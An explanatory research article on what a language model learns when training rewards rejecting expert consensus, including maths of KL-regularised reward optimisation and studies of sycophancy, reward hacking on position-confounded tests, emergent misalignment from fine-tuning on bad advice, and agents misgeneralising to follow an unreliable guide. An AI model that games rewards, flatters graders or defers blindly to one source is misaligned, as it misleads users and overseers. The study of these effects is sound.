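# What a language model learns when it is trained to reject mainstream positions, and when the replacement is loyalty to one source

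## What does it mean to train a model against the consensus?

Contrarian training favours a language model's answers because they depart from the consensus, meaning the answer that most experts or established institutions give to a question. Developers can have good reasons for it, such as correcting the outdated advice that models repeat, but they can also have political ones. The training discourages the consensus answer without necessarily supplying a new one. A model that loses reward for repeating what medical bodies say about a drug must still answer questions about the drug, so it needs a substitute rule for choosing its answers. The worry is that this substitute might be loyalty to one source, which would leave the model relying on a narrower authority than the one it gave up. The public case that most resembles this is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which searched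 for Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions.

### How a model comes by its answers

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model continues an instruction as it would any other passage. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the Gregorian calendar.

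The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model questions with finished answers and train it to reproduce those answers token by token. The objective is still prediction, but on different text. Training raises log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer y after the question x.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers y to a prompt x, a scoring rule r gives each one a number r(x, y), and training shifts the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. This raises the average of r(x, y) over answers that the model itself writes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes the two methods by whether the model trains on supplied answers or its own generations. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on thousands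 of human rankings to estimate how much people would like a new answer. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". A model can raise its score without getting better at giving people what they want. Actual training recipes have more steps than this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists three rounds of base training, followed by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

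Unlike training, a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, and removing it restores the model's original behavior. Lawfare, a site on law and security, quotes a line about formatting from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic, and observes that such prompts may change rapidly. Anthropic also trains Claude on a long statement of its intended values, which does change the weights. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the statement at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the system prompt.

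### Three ways to make a model contrarian

A developer who wants a contrarian model can fine-tune it on example answers that reject the consensus, or score consensus answers lower during reinforcement learning. The easiest option is to instruct the model in the system prompt to distrust mainstream sources.

These methods differ in where the alternative to the consensus comes from. Whoever writes dissenting training examples also chooses the positions that replace the consensus. A reward for dissent may specify only what to avoid. In that case, the alternatives come from the model's own attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones earn the reward. An instruction to dissent relies on what the model already associates with distrust of the mainstream, and its effect ends when someone deletes it.

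A result about fine-tuning on examples may not hold for training with a reward, or for prompting. The methods sometimes agree, but researchers can only know that by running both. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models fine-tuned on bad advice became broadly misaligned, meaning they were harmful or deceptive on subjects the training didn't cover. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice had the same effect.

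In other studies, a small difference in method changed the outcome. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of recent news events, one event at a time. They generated the training answers with two prompts. The first told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the second described a world in which the falsehood was true. They then trained on only the questions and answers, without the prompts. For 11 of the 12 events, answers written with the first prompt produced more misalignment than answers written with the second. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but not if the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. Since such small changes can alter the result,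 a finding about training on dissenting examples may not hold for training with a reward.

### Five rules, one answer

Suppose someone asks how a daily cup of orrel tea, an invented drink, affects blood pressure. The model can give one of five answers: the tea raises it a lot, raises it a little, has no effect, lowers it a little, or lowers it a lot. At the time of training, medical bodies hold that the tea raises blood pressure a little. Training gives no reward for that answer and full reward for any other, and the model learns to reply that the tea lowers blood pressure a little. At least five different rules that the model could have learned in place of following the consensus would produce that reply.

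The crudest lesson a model could learn from this training is negation, which means finding the consensus position and reversing it. The model might instead take on a contrarian persona, a character with linked traits and beliefs, in this case someone convinced that officials scare people away from cheap remedies. Marks and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. On their account, a model learns many characters in pre-training, and each later example makes it more like the sort of character who would have given that answer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about narrow rules in *Claude's Constitution*, the statement of values that Anthropic uses in training. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might become the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping the person.

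A sycophantic model, which agrees with its user or grader, would give the same reply if the person marking its answers drank orrel tea and believed it worked. A model loyal to one newsletter (the Vale Letter, also invented) would give that reply if the newsletter recommended the tea. A model that weighs the evidence would do so if the best trial so far had found a small drop.

Two years later in this example, larger trials have confirmed the small drop, and the medical bodies have changed their advice to match. The user who asks this time thinks the tea does nothing. The publisher of the Vale Letter has started selling the tea and writes that it works wonders.

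| Substitute | Reply in training | Reply two years later | What the reply follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation of the consensus | Lowers it a little | Raises it a little | The reverse of expert opinion |
| Contrarian persona | Lowers it a little | Raises it a lot | A story in which officials hide a danger |
| Agreement with the user or grader | Lowers it a little | Changes nothing | The person asking or marking |
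| Source loyalty | Lowers it a little | Lowers it a lot | The Vale Letter |
| Weighing of evidence | Lowers it a little | Lowers it a little | The trials |

All five models scored perfectly in training. The one that weighs evidence now gives the consensus answer, which the old rule would penalise, and the one that negates the consensus has returned to a view that the experts dropped. A real model could well mix these rules or use different ones for different subjects, which would make it harder to diagnose than the models in the table.

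Small models trained from scratch do split this way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 of them to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. A model could succeed on the training data either by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets nested properly, because every string passed both tests or failed both. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy. New strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order showed that some models counted, others checked nesting, and a small group used only the first symbol. Both the number of layers and the random seed affected which rule a model learned.

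*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a similar result from reinforcement learning on ordinary language models. The researchers used multiple-choice arithmetic in which the right answer was always option A, so solving the problem and picking A earned the same reward. When they shuffled the options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some of the larger Qwen2.5 models still solved the problems. The researchers also tried one moral question with a harmful option and an honest one. The most affected model picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when they moved it to B, so its choice depended on the position. Changing only one thing, such as the newsletter's opinion, would work as a test for the tea too.

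### Wrong, or merely official

A model can reject a consensus position because the evidence is against it, or because it is the consensus position. Psychologists call the second habit anticonformity and distinguish it from independence, which means choosing a position regardless of whether the majority holds it. On a question where the experts are wrong, an anticonformist model and one that follows the evidence both reject the consensus. If expert opinion then changes but the evidence does not, only the anticonformist model changes its position.

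Expert agreement is evidence, since experts have usually seen more of the data than anyone else. A model that weighs evidence well should therefore move a little towards the experts when they change their minds. Moving away from them is the sign of anticonformity.

Source loyalty needs its own measure. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) supplies a usable one, the Source Preference Index, for questions with a numerical answer. If ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from one chosen source and c is the average of the other sources that take a position, then

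SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c).

Suppose the other sources average 10, the chosen source gives 30 and the model answers 25. The index is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75, where 0 means the model's answer matches the other sources' average and 1 means it matches the chosen source's figure. A high value alone doesn't show loyalty, because the chosen source might have better data. An experimenter would also have to raise and lower that source's figure while keeping the evidence fixed, and find that the model's answer followed both times.

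### The case for dissent

A consensus can be mistaken or out of date, and models sometimes repeat it uncritically. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) examined 1,535 medical questions that the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, had reviewed more than once. The verdict changed on 512 of them, a third, most often from "not enough information" to a firm answer; outright reversals were less common. Eight models, the newest from January 2025, gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Those rates are weak evidence that the models had learned old verdicts, because there were three verdicts to choose from and random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Stronger evidence is that scores fell on more recent questions, and that older reviews appeared more often in the one training corpus the researchers could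 search.

Newer models have a milder form of this problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and fully adopted it in 77.9%. Keeping the old advice probably explains little of that gap. In the small model the researchers examined most closely, only 5.9% of answers kept outdated content, and common faults included missing qualifiers and partial revisions.

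*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests something closer to the behaviour critics complain of. The researchers wrote puzzles as laboratory reports in which one reading satisfied 23 of 24 constraints and a rival satisfied 22 but fitted textbook biology better. Claude Opus 5 found the 23-constraint reading in 27% of cases, and in 79% once the researchers removed the pull towards textbook biology. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 65% to 77%, a difference that could be chance. The biology was synthetic, and the researchers do not call the 23-constraint reading the more scientific one.

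This supports training models to weigh evidence much more than it supports rewarding them for dissent. In both medical studies, the right answer was the newer expert view. Rewarding models for departing from expert advice would have penalized them for giving the corrected answer as soon as experts adopted it.

### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would reward a model for departing from consensus positions on one set of questions. On new questions, they would then change what a single source says while holding the evidence fixed, and compare the model with a copy that had the same amount of ordinary training. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published this test, and a search for it found only similar experiments.

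Among studies that train on example answers, the closest is by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, but they measured general misalignment and never varied a source. Among studies that train with rewards, the closest is *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which challenges a model's first answer and then rewards the model if its final answer is correct. This training cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B abandoned correct answers from 10.3% to 1.0%, but it does not reward the model simply for disagreeing with an accepted answer.

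In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 ten papers about a physical constant, all from viXra, an archive of fringe science. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. When asked whether a closed formula for the constant exists, GPT-5.1 without the papers or instructions answered no, and two physicists scored its answer 7 and 8 out of 10. With them, it answered yes, and both physicists gave it zero. The researchers named the authority themselves, so the result cannot show a model finding one on its own.

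*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports what six models cited when their stored memory described the user as distrustful of mainstream media but named no favoured outlet. Citations of misinformation and conspiracy articles rose by 6.3 percentage points overall. Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing them in 24% of answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited any. The study did not train the models, though, and the memory described the user's own attitude, so simple agreement with the user would produce the same shift.

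## If the consensus answer is penalised, what does the reward favour instead?

If experts answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model penalised for giving the consensus answer can earn its reward only by answering no. Most questions, though, have more than two possible answers. With K possible answers, a reward for dissent is the same for all K − 1 that differ from the consensus. The question about orrel tea had five possible answers, so four earn the full reward. A request for a paragraph about the tea has too many possible replies to list.

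How often the trained model gives each of the remaining answers depends on how likely that answer was before training, and on any other preferences of the graders (the people or AI models that judge its answers).

### What training aims for

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the version they started with. Without it, the model can wander into strange text that happens to score well. Take a single question and write y for a possible answer. Training then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

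Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) is the reward for it. Both sums run over all possible answers. The first is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The positive number b sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a large b keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

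The best choice is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) over all the answers. Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so p*(y) is proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b).

To see why this is the best choice, rearrange it to get r(y) = b log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + b log Z, and put that in place of r(y) in the expression above. The p₀ terms cancel, leaving

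b log Z − b Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so p* is better than every other choice.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution, whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, as does *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). Under this reading, if the reward in contrarian training is equal for four answers, it can't change which of the four is most likely.

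Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and makes the point exact:

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = (p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / b).

If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio stays where it was.

### A small bonus for one source's answer

Suppose the starting model gives the consensus answer about orrel tea 70% of the time and the four alternatives 12%, 8%, 6% and 4% of the time. Suppose also that b is 0.25, and that any dissenting answer earns a reward of 1 and the consensus answer earns 0. These numbers are invented, and a different b would change the results a good deal. Training multiplies the probability of each dissenting answer by exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6, leaves the probability of the consensus answer alone, and then rescales all five to add up to 1.

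| Answer | Before training | Reward of 1 for any dissent | Extra 0.25 for "lowers it a lot" | Extra 1 for "lowers it a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it a little (consensus) | 70% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Lowers it a little | 12% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 4.9% |
| No effect | 8% | 25.6% | 21.0% | 3.3% |
| Raises it a lot | 6% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 2.4% |
| Lowers it a lot | 4% | 12.8% | 28.5% | 88.9% |

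With a plain reward for dissent, the consensus answer falls to about 4% and the most common alternative rises to about 38%. The alternatives keep their relative proportions, so "lowers it a little" is still three times as likely as "lowers it a lot", as it was before training. The model's most likely dissenting answer is therefore the one it was already most likely to give.

One prolific writer might have written much of that dissent. If one author wrote most of the pre-training text that questioned the official line on tea, the model would end up echoing that author even though no grader preferred them. This would not be source loyalty, because the model would keep repeating the author's old opinion after the author had changed it.

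Now suppose that the Vale Letter had claimed from the start that the tea lowers blood pressure a lot, and that the graders read it and believe it. If they add a bonus of 0.25 to that answer, its share rises from 12.8% to 28.5%, making it the second most common answer. A bonus of 1 raises its share to 88.9%. Each extra 0.25 multiplies the answer's odds by about 2.7, because the odds grow exponentially with the bonus. A bonus of 0.48, less than half the reward for dissent, would give the Vale Letter's answer a majority.

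A smaller penalty on drift has a similar effect. With b at 0.1 instead of 0.25, the small bonus of 0.25 raises the Vale Letter's answer to 65%.

Under the formula, an answer that starts at zero probability stays there, whatever its reward. In practice, a rare answer can also go unrewarded, because the model learns from the answers it samples. If it samples eight answers to the tea question, there is about a 28% chance that the 4% answer is among them. Real training algorithms also only approximate the optimum p*, so p* shows which way training pushes the model but may overstate how far the model moves.

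### Do graders favour answers that match their views?

To judge whether a bonus is realistic, we can convert it into how often graders would pick the favoured answer. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a grader picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. If two answers are otherwise equal, graders pick the favoured one 56% of the time with a bonus of 0.25 and 73% of the time with a bonus of 1. A 56–44 split would be hard to notice by reading a few of the graders' decisions.

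*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of preference data, used 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model fitted to these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the human choices in data it hadn't seen. No single feature shifted the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

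That feature concerns the user's beliefs, which could differ from the grader's. The two were probably close in this dataset, because the graders judged the answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The feature is still indirect evidence for the bonus in the tea example, which depends on what the graders believe.

In newer work, the pattern looks weaker and more dependent on who does the grading. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its graders from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of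 the preference for agreement appeared where the user had made a valid claim and agreeing was right.

The differences between groups of graders were larger on some kinds of question. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, graders in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The two datasets differ in their questions and instructions as well as their graders. Even so, human feedback does not reward agreement in general, though a particular pool of graders can. If a developer recruited graders from one newsletter's readers, they might reward that newsletter's opinions far more strongly than any of these three pools did.

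The values emphasised in an AI grader's instructions can also affect which answers it rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that would make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B using scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. Among randomly chosen values, some increased such agreement and others reduced it. An instruction to reward "courage" or "independent thinking" might similarly favour some dissenting views over others, but that would need to be tested separately.

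In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) connect preferences like these to the formula. They prove that training increases a trait when answers with the trait have a higher average reward weight, exp(r(y)/b), than answers without it. To test this, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the formula predicts, picking the top-scoring reply from larger and larger samples made the model agree with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

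They also suggest a reason for the lean that fits the tea example well. A grader who shares the user's misconception may prefer the answer they both believe. If so, the bias should be worse when the person who writes a question also marks the answers. They didn't test this conjecture.

### When the reward model is a poor copy

A reward model copies its graders imperfectly, and training can exploit the errors in the copy.

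Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human graders with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

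The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when they picked the best of n sampled answers, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning. In both, α describes how fast optimisation helps at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty on drift acted much like stopping early. It didn't make the answers better for a given amount of drift.

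Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation in both kinds of training and in selection among finished answers.

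The best recent estimate of how far optimisation can safely go comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 labelled pairs. If M is the number of pairs and K now stands for the allowed KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

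√min(log M, K).

The allowed drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. By this rule, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 pairs to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The study selected among finished answers or reweighted them, without training a language model or using human preferences.

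In contrarian training, over-optimisation is most likely to matter when graders want something subtle, such as well-argued dissent. A reward model could learn to reward superficial signs of it, perhaps a confident tone or a mention of a writer the graders like, and training would then produce more and more of those signs. Better reward models would help with that, but not if the graders really do prefer the Vale Letter's answer, because even a perfect model of their preferences would score that answer higher.

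### A truth reward with a political lean

Reward models sometimes acquire a preference that isn't evident in their labels. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts, and three sizes of the Pythia language model, training each of the 12 combinations five times. They removed the explicitly political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually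 favoured them more strongly.

The reward models' political lean isn't explained very well by left-leaning statements being more often true. That explanation is plausible for a topic like climate change, where one side of a pair may agree with the science and the other may not. But the lean towards the left was about 0.07 points of reward for climate change and 0.23 for labour unions, adding each topic's own effect to the overall one. On the death penalty, the models favoured the right by about 0.15. Whether unions deserve support or murderers deserve execution is largely a question of values, which training on scientific facts shouldn't settle.

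The models may instead have learned something correlated with truth. Pythia was trained on a huge amount of text before this training. If established facts and left-leaning opinions tend to appear in similar places in that text, such as encyclopaedias and university websites, then rewarding the facts could also raise the scores of the opinions. This would explain why the lean extends to questions of value. It would also mean that the reward models had partly learned to recognise a kind of source.

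The lean could also come from the data. False statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, which AI models had written, but no clear relationship on the other three datasets. Such a crude check could miss differences in tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more like a textbook.

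The 11 results out of 12 are also less striking than 11 heads in 12 coin tosses, because the combinations share four datasets and one family of models. The pattern across topics favours a learned association over the explanation that the left is right more often, but it can't rule out an artefact of the statements. Pairs in which both statements are true would be a better test, because a preference for truth alone would give no reason to favour either side.

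The study tested only reward models and didn't train a language model against them. A developer who sees such a lean might try to cancel it by penalising consensus positions. If the association is real, that would penalise well-established facts along with opinions about unions. Rewarding dissent might also favour other things associated with it. In the pre-training text, dissent from medical bodies could appear alongside particular politics, remedies or authors, and training could then favour all of them without any grader intending it.

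### When "say what S says" is the best rule

The formula treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. A habit that earns reward across thousands of questions can therefore spread more easily than thousands of unrelated adjustments. Under some conditions, the best available habit will be to repeat the claims of the graders' favourite source (S).

S needs to have a known view on most of the questions, because the rule is useless where S has never said anything. The graders need to share those views. S also needs to disagree with the consensus most of the time, because following S earns no reward for dissent where S repeats the official advice.

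Suppose, again with invented numbers, that S has a known view on 90% of the questions and the graders prefer that view on 90% of those. A model that follows S then earns the graders' bonus on 81% of questions, while a model that weighs the evidence might choose the graders' preferred answer on 40%. Each grader has only marked up answers that seemed correct to them, and nobody has asked for loyalty to S, but S's articles happen to be the best available record of what the graders think.

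A model that knew the graders' opinions directly could earn even more reward by repeating them. Only questions on which S and the graders disagree would distinguish it from the model that follows S.

It also matters how easy each rule is to learn. Neural networks often show a simplicity bias, meaning they rely on simple features of the data even when more complex ones would work as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Every network relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. The result may be less absolute than it first seemed, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026)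 used a spectral method on the same task and found networks that do attend to the vehicles.

According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a language model that has learned an easy feature, such as a familiar phrase, predicts the text better even if it has learned nothing about the meaning. This leaves less error to push it towards learning the meaning, which is harder.

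How long does the simple rule last? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to data compression. The total cost of a rule is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of bits the rule wastes on each example by predicting it imperfectly. With little data, the shorter rule wins. A longer and more accurate rule takes over once N exceeds its extra length divided by the bits it saves per example. If weighing the evidence took 10,000 more bits to describe than following S but saved 0.05 bits per question, the switch would come at 200,000 questions. If it saved 0.5 bits, it would come at 20,000.

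In experiments with coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue, networks switched from one feature to another close to where this theory predicted. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

All this assumes that the longer rule, weighing the evidence, predicts the training signal better than following S does. That is true when the graders judge answers by the evidence, and enough data should then eventually favour the model that weighs it. But if the graders share S's views, following S is both the shorter rule and the better predictor of what they will reward, so training on more questions marked by the same graders would only favour it more strongly.

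Pre-training complicates the comparison because it makes some rules easier to learn afterwards. A model pre-trained on thousands of S's articles needs little further training to reproduce S's opinions. Its pre-training data also includes many trial reports and arguments about evidence, so it might learn to weigh evidence with less training than a network that starts from nothing. The digit experiments can't show which effect is larger in a language model.

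### Following a guide who is wrong

Even an entirely correct reward can produce a model that follows a source, if that source is reliable throughout training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level, so the agent learned to head there and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. The paper distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong. Graders who give a bonus for the Vale Letter's opinions have misspecified the reward. If the Vale Letter had instead been right about everything during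 training and become unreliable only after its publisher started selling tea, a model that kept following it would be misgeneralising.

In the closest experiment to "say what S says", Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. A simulated partner that knew the order was sometimes present during training, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could observe the penalties it was collecting, which gave it the information it needed to stop, but it kept following the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

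*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, reports that it would even repeat the wrong route after the guide had left. The agent had never been rewarded for following, though its training included a separate task of predicting where its partner was, which may have made following easier to learn. A navigation agent is very different from a language model that favours one newsletter, and several other examples in Shah and colleagues were designed to show the effect, so they don't indicate how common it is. Still, the guide experiment shows that correct rewards and visible mistakes aren't always enough to stop a system from relying on a source that was reliable in training.

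### What breaks the proxy

Training stops rewarding a model for following S when it includes enough cases in which S differs from the intended answer. Shah and colleagues report a proposal to train the sphere agent with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn when a partner is worth following. In CoinRun, adding more varied levels did prevent the problem.

A few such cases may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that a system can ignore rare cases and still have a nearly perfect average reward. It proposes training on the situations where the system falls furthest short of the best possible result, instead of maximising the average. This made misgeneralisation less common but didn't eliminate it.

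For a language model, the useful cases would include questions on which S is clearly wrong or has changed position without new evidence, and questions on which S agrees with the experts. Graders with varied views would also weaken the link between S and the reward. In the tea example, if a quarter of the graders favour each of the four dissenting answers and give their favourite a bonus of 1, every dissenting answer has an average bonus of 0.25. The Vale Letter's answer then ends up at 13.1%, almost the same as the 12.8% it had without any bonus, although each grader is as partisan as before. The consensus answer falls from 4.1% to 1.5% because all the graders dislike it. Using graders with varied views who all distrust the same institutions therefore removes one source's advantage, but the consensus is still not judged more fairly.

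The order of training may also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports an experiment with 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. The agents were then offered pairs of objects, including some that no agent had seen, to test which they would go for. They kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features.

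Suppose a language model learns to defer to reputable sources and is later rewarded for dissent. If the maze result carries over, the reward could change which source the model relies on without removing its habit of relying on one. Mazes are weak evidence for this, but an experimenter could test it by giving the same contrarian training to two copies of a model, only one of which had first learned to defer to sources.

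## Can a model learn to trust a source whatever it says?

The agent that followed its guide to the wrong spheres could see where the guide was going. A language model can usually identify a source only by a name attached to some text, so any trust it learns has to depend on that name. "Trust" here means only that a claim changes the model's answers more when it comes from that source.

In the closest demonstration, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on statements from two made-up sources, only one of them reliable. They found that the model later absorbed new claims from the reliable source more fully. They call this implicit meta-learning because the model picks up a habit about how to learn that the training wasn't designed to teach.

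### Two tags with different records

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and wrote definitions linking the aliases to the people. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that stood for its source. Because the tags were random, the model couldn't have known anything about them beforehand.

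In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. If one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so one might link an alias to Socrates when the answers said that person had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them across documents.

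The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It had no questions about these people, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new people, counting the definition as correct whichever tag it carried. The model did better on people whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had fitted both sets of definitions about equally well in training, so the difference was in how much it used them.

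The researchers ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, so a lucky choice of string can't explain the result. They describe the effect as small but significant.

### When the tag outweighs the facts

So far the model's behaviour is sensible, since it favoured a source that had always been right over one that had always been wrong. The results were more troubling when the researchers made the tags less informative. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and learned definitions according to whether they fitted the questions. Its preference for the more reliable tag grew as the difference in reliability increased.

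At 95%, definitions with the reliable tag were wrong for one person in 20, and definitions with the unreliable tag were right for one person in 20. The model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. Of the experiment's results, this is the closest to a model trusting a source whatever it says.

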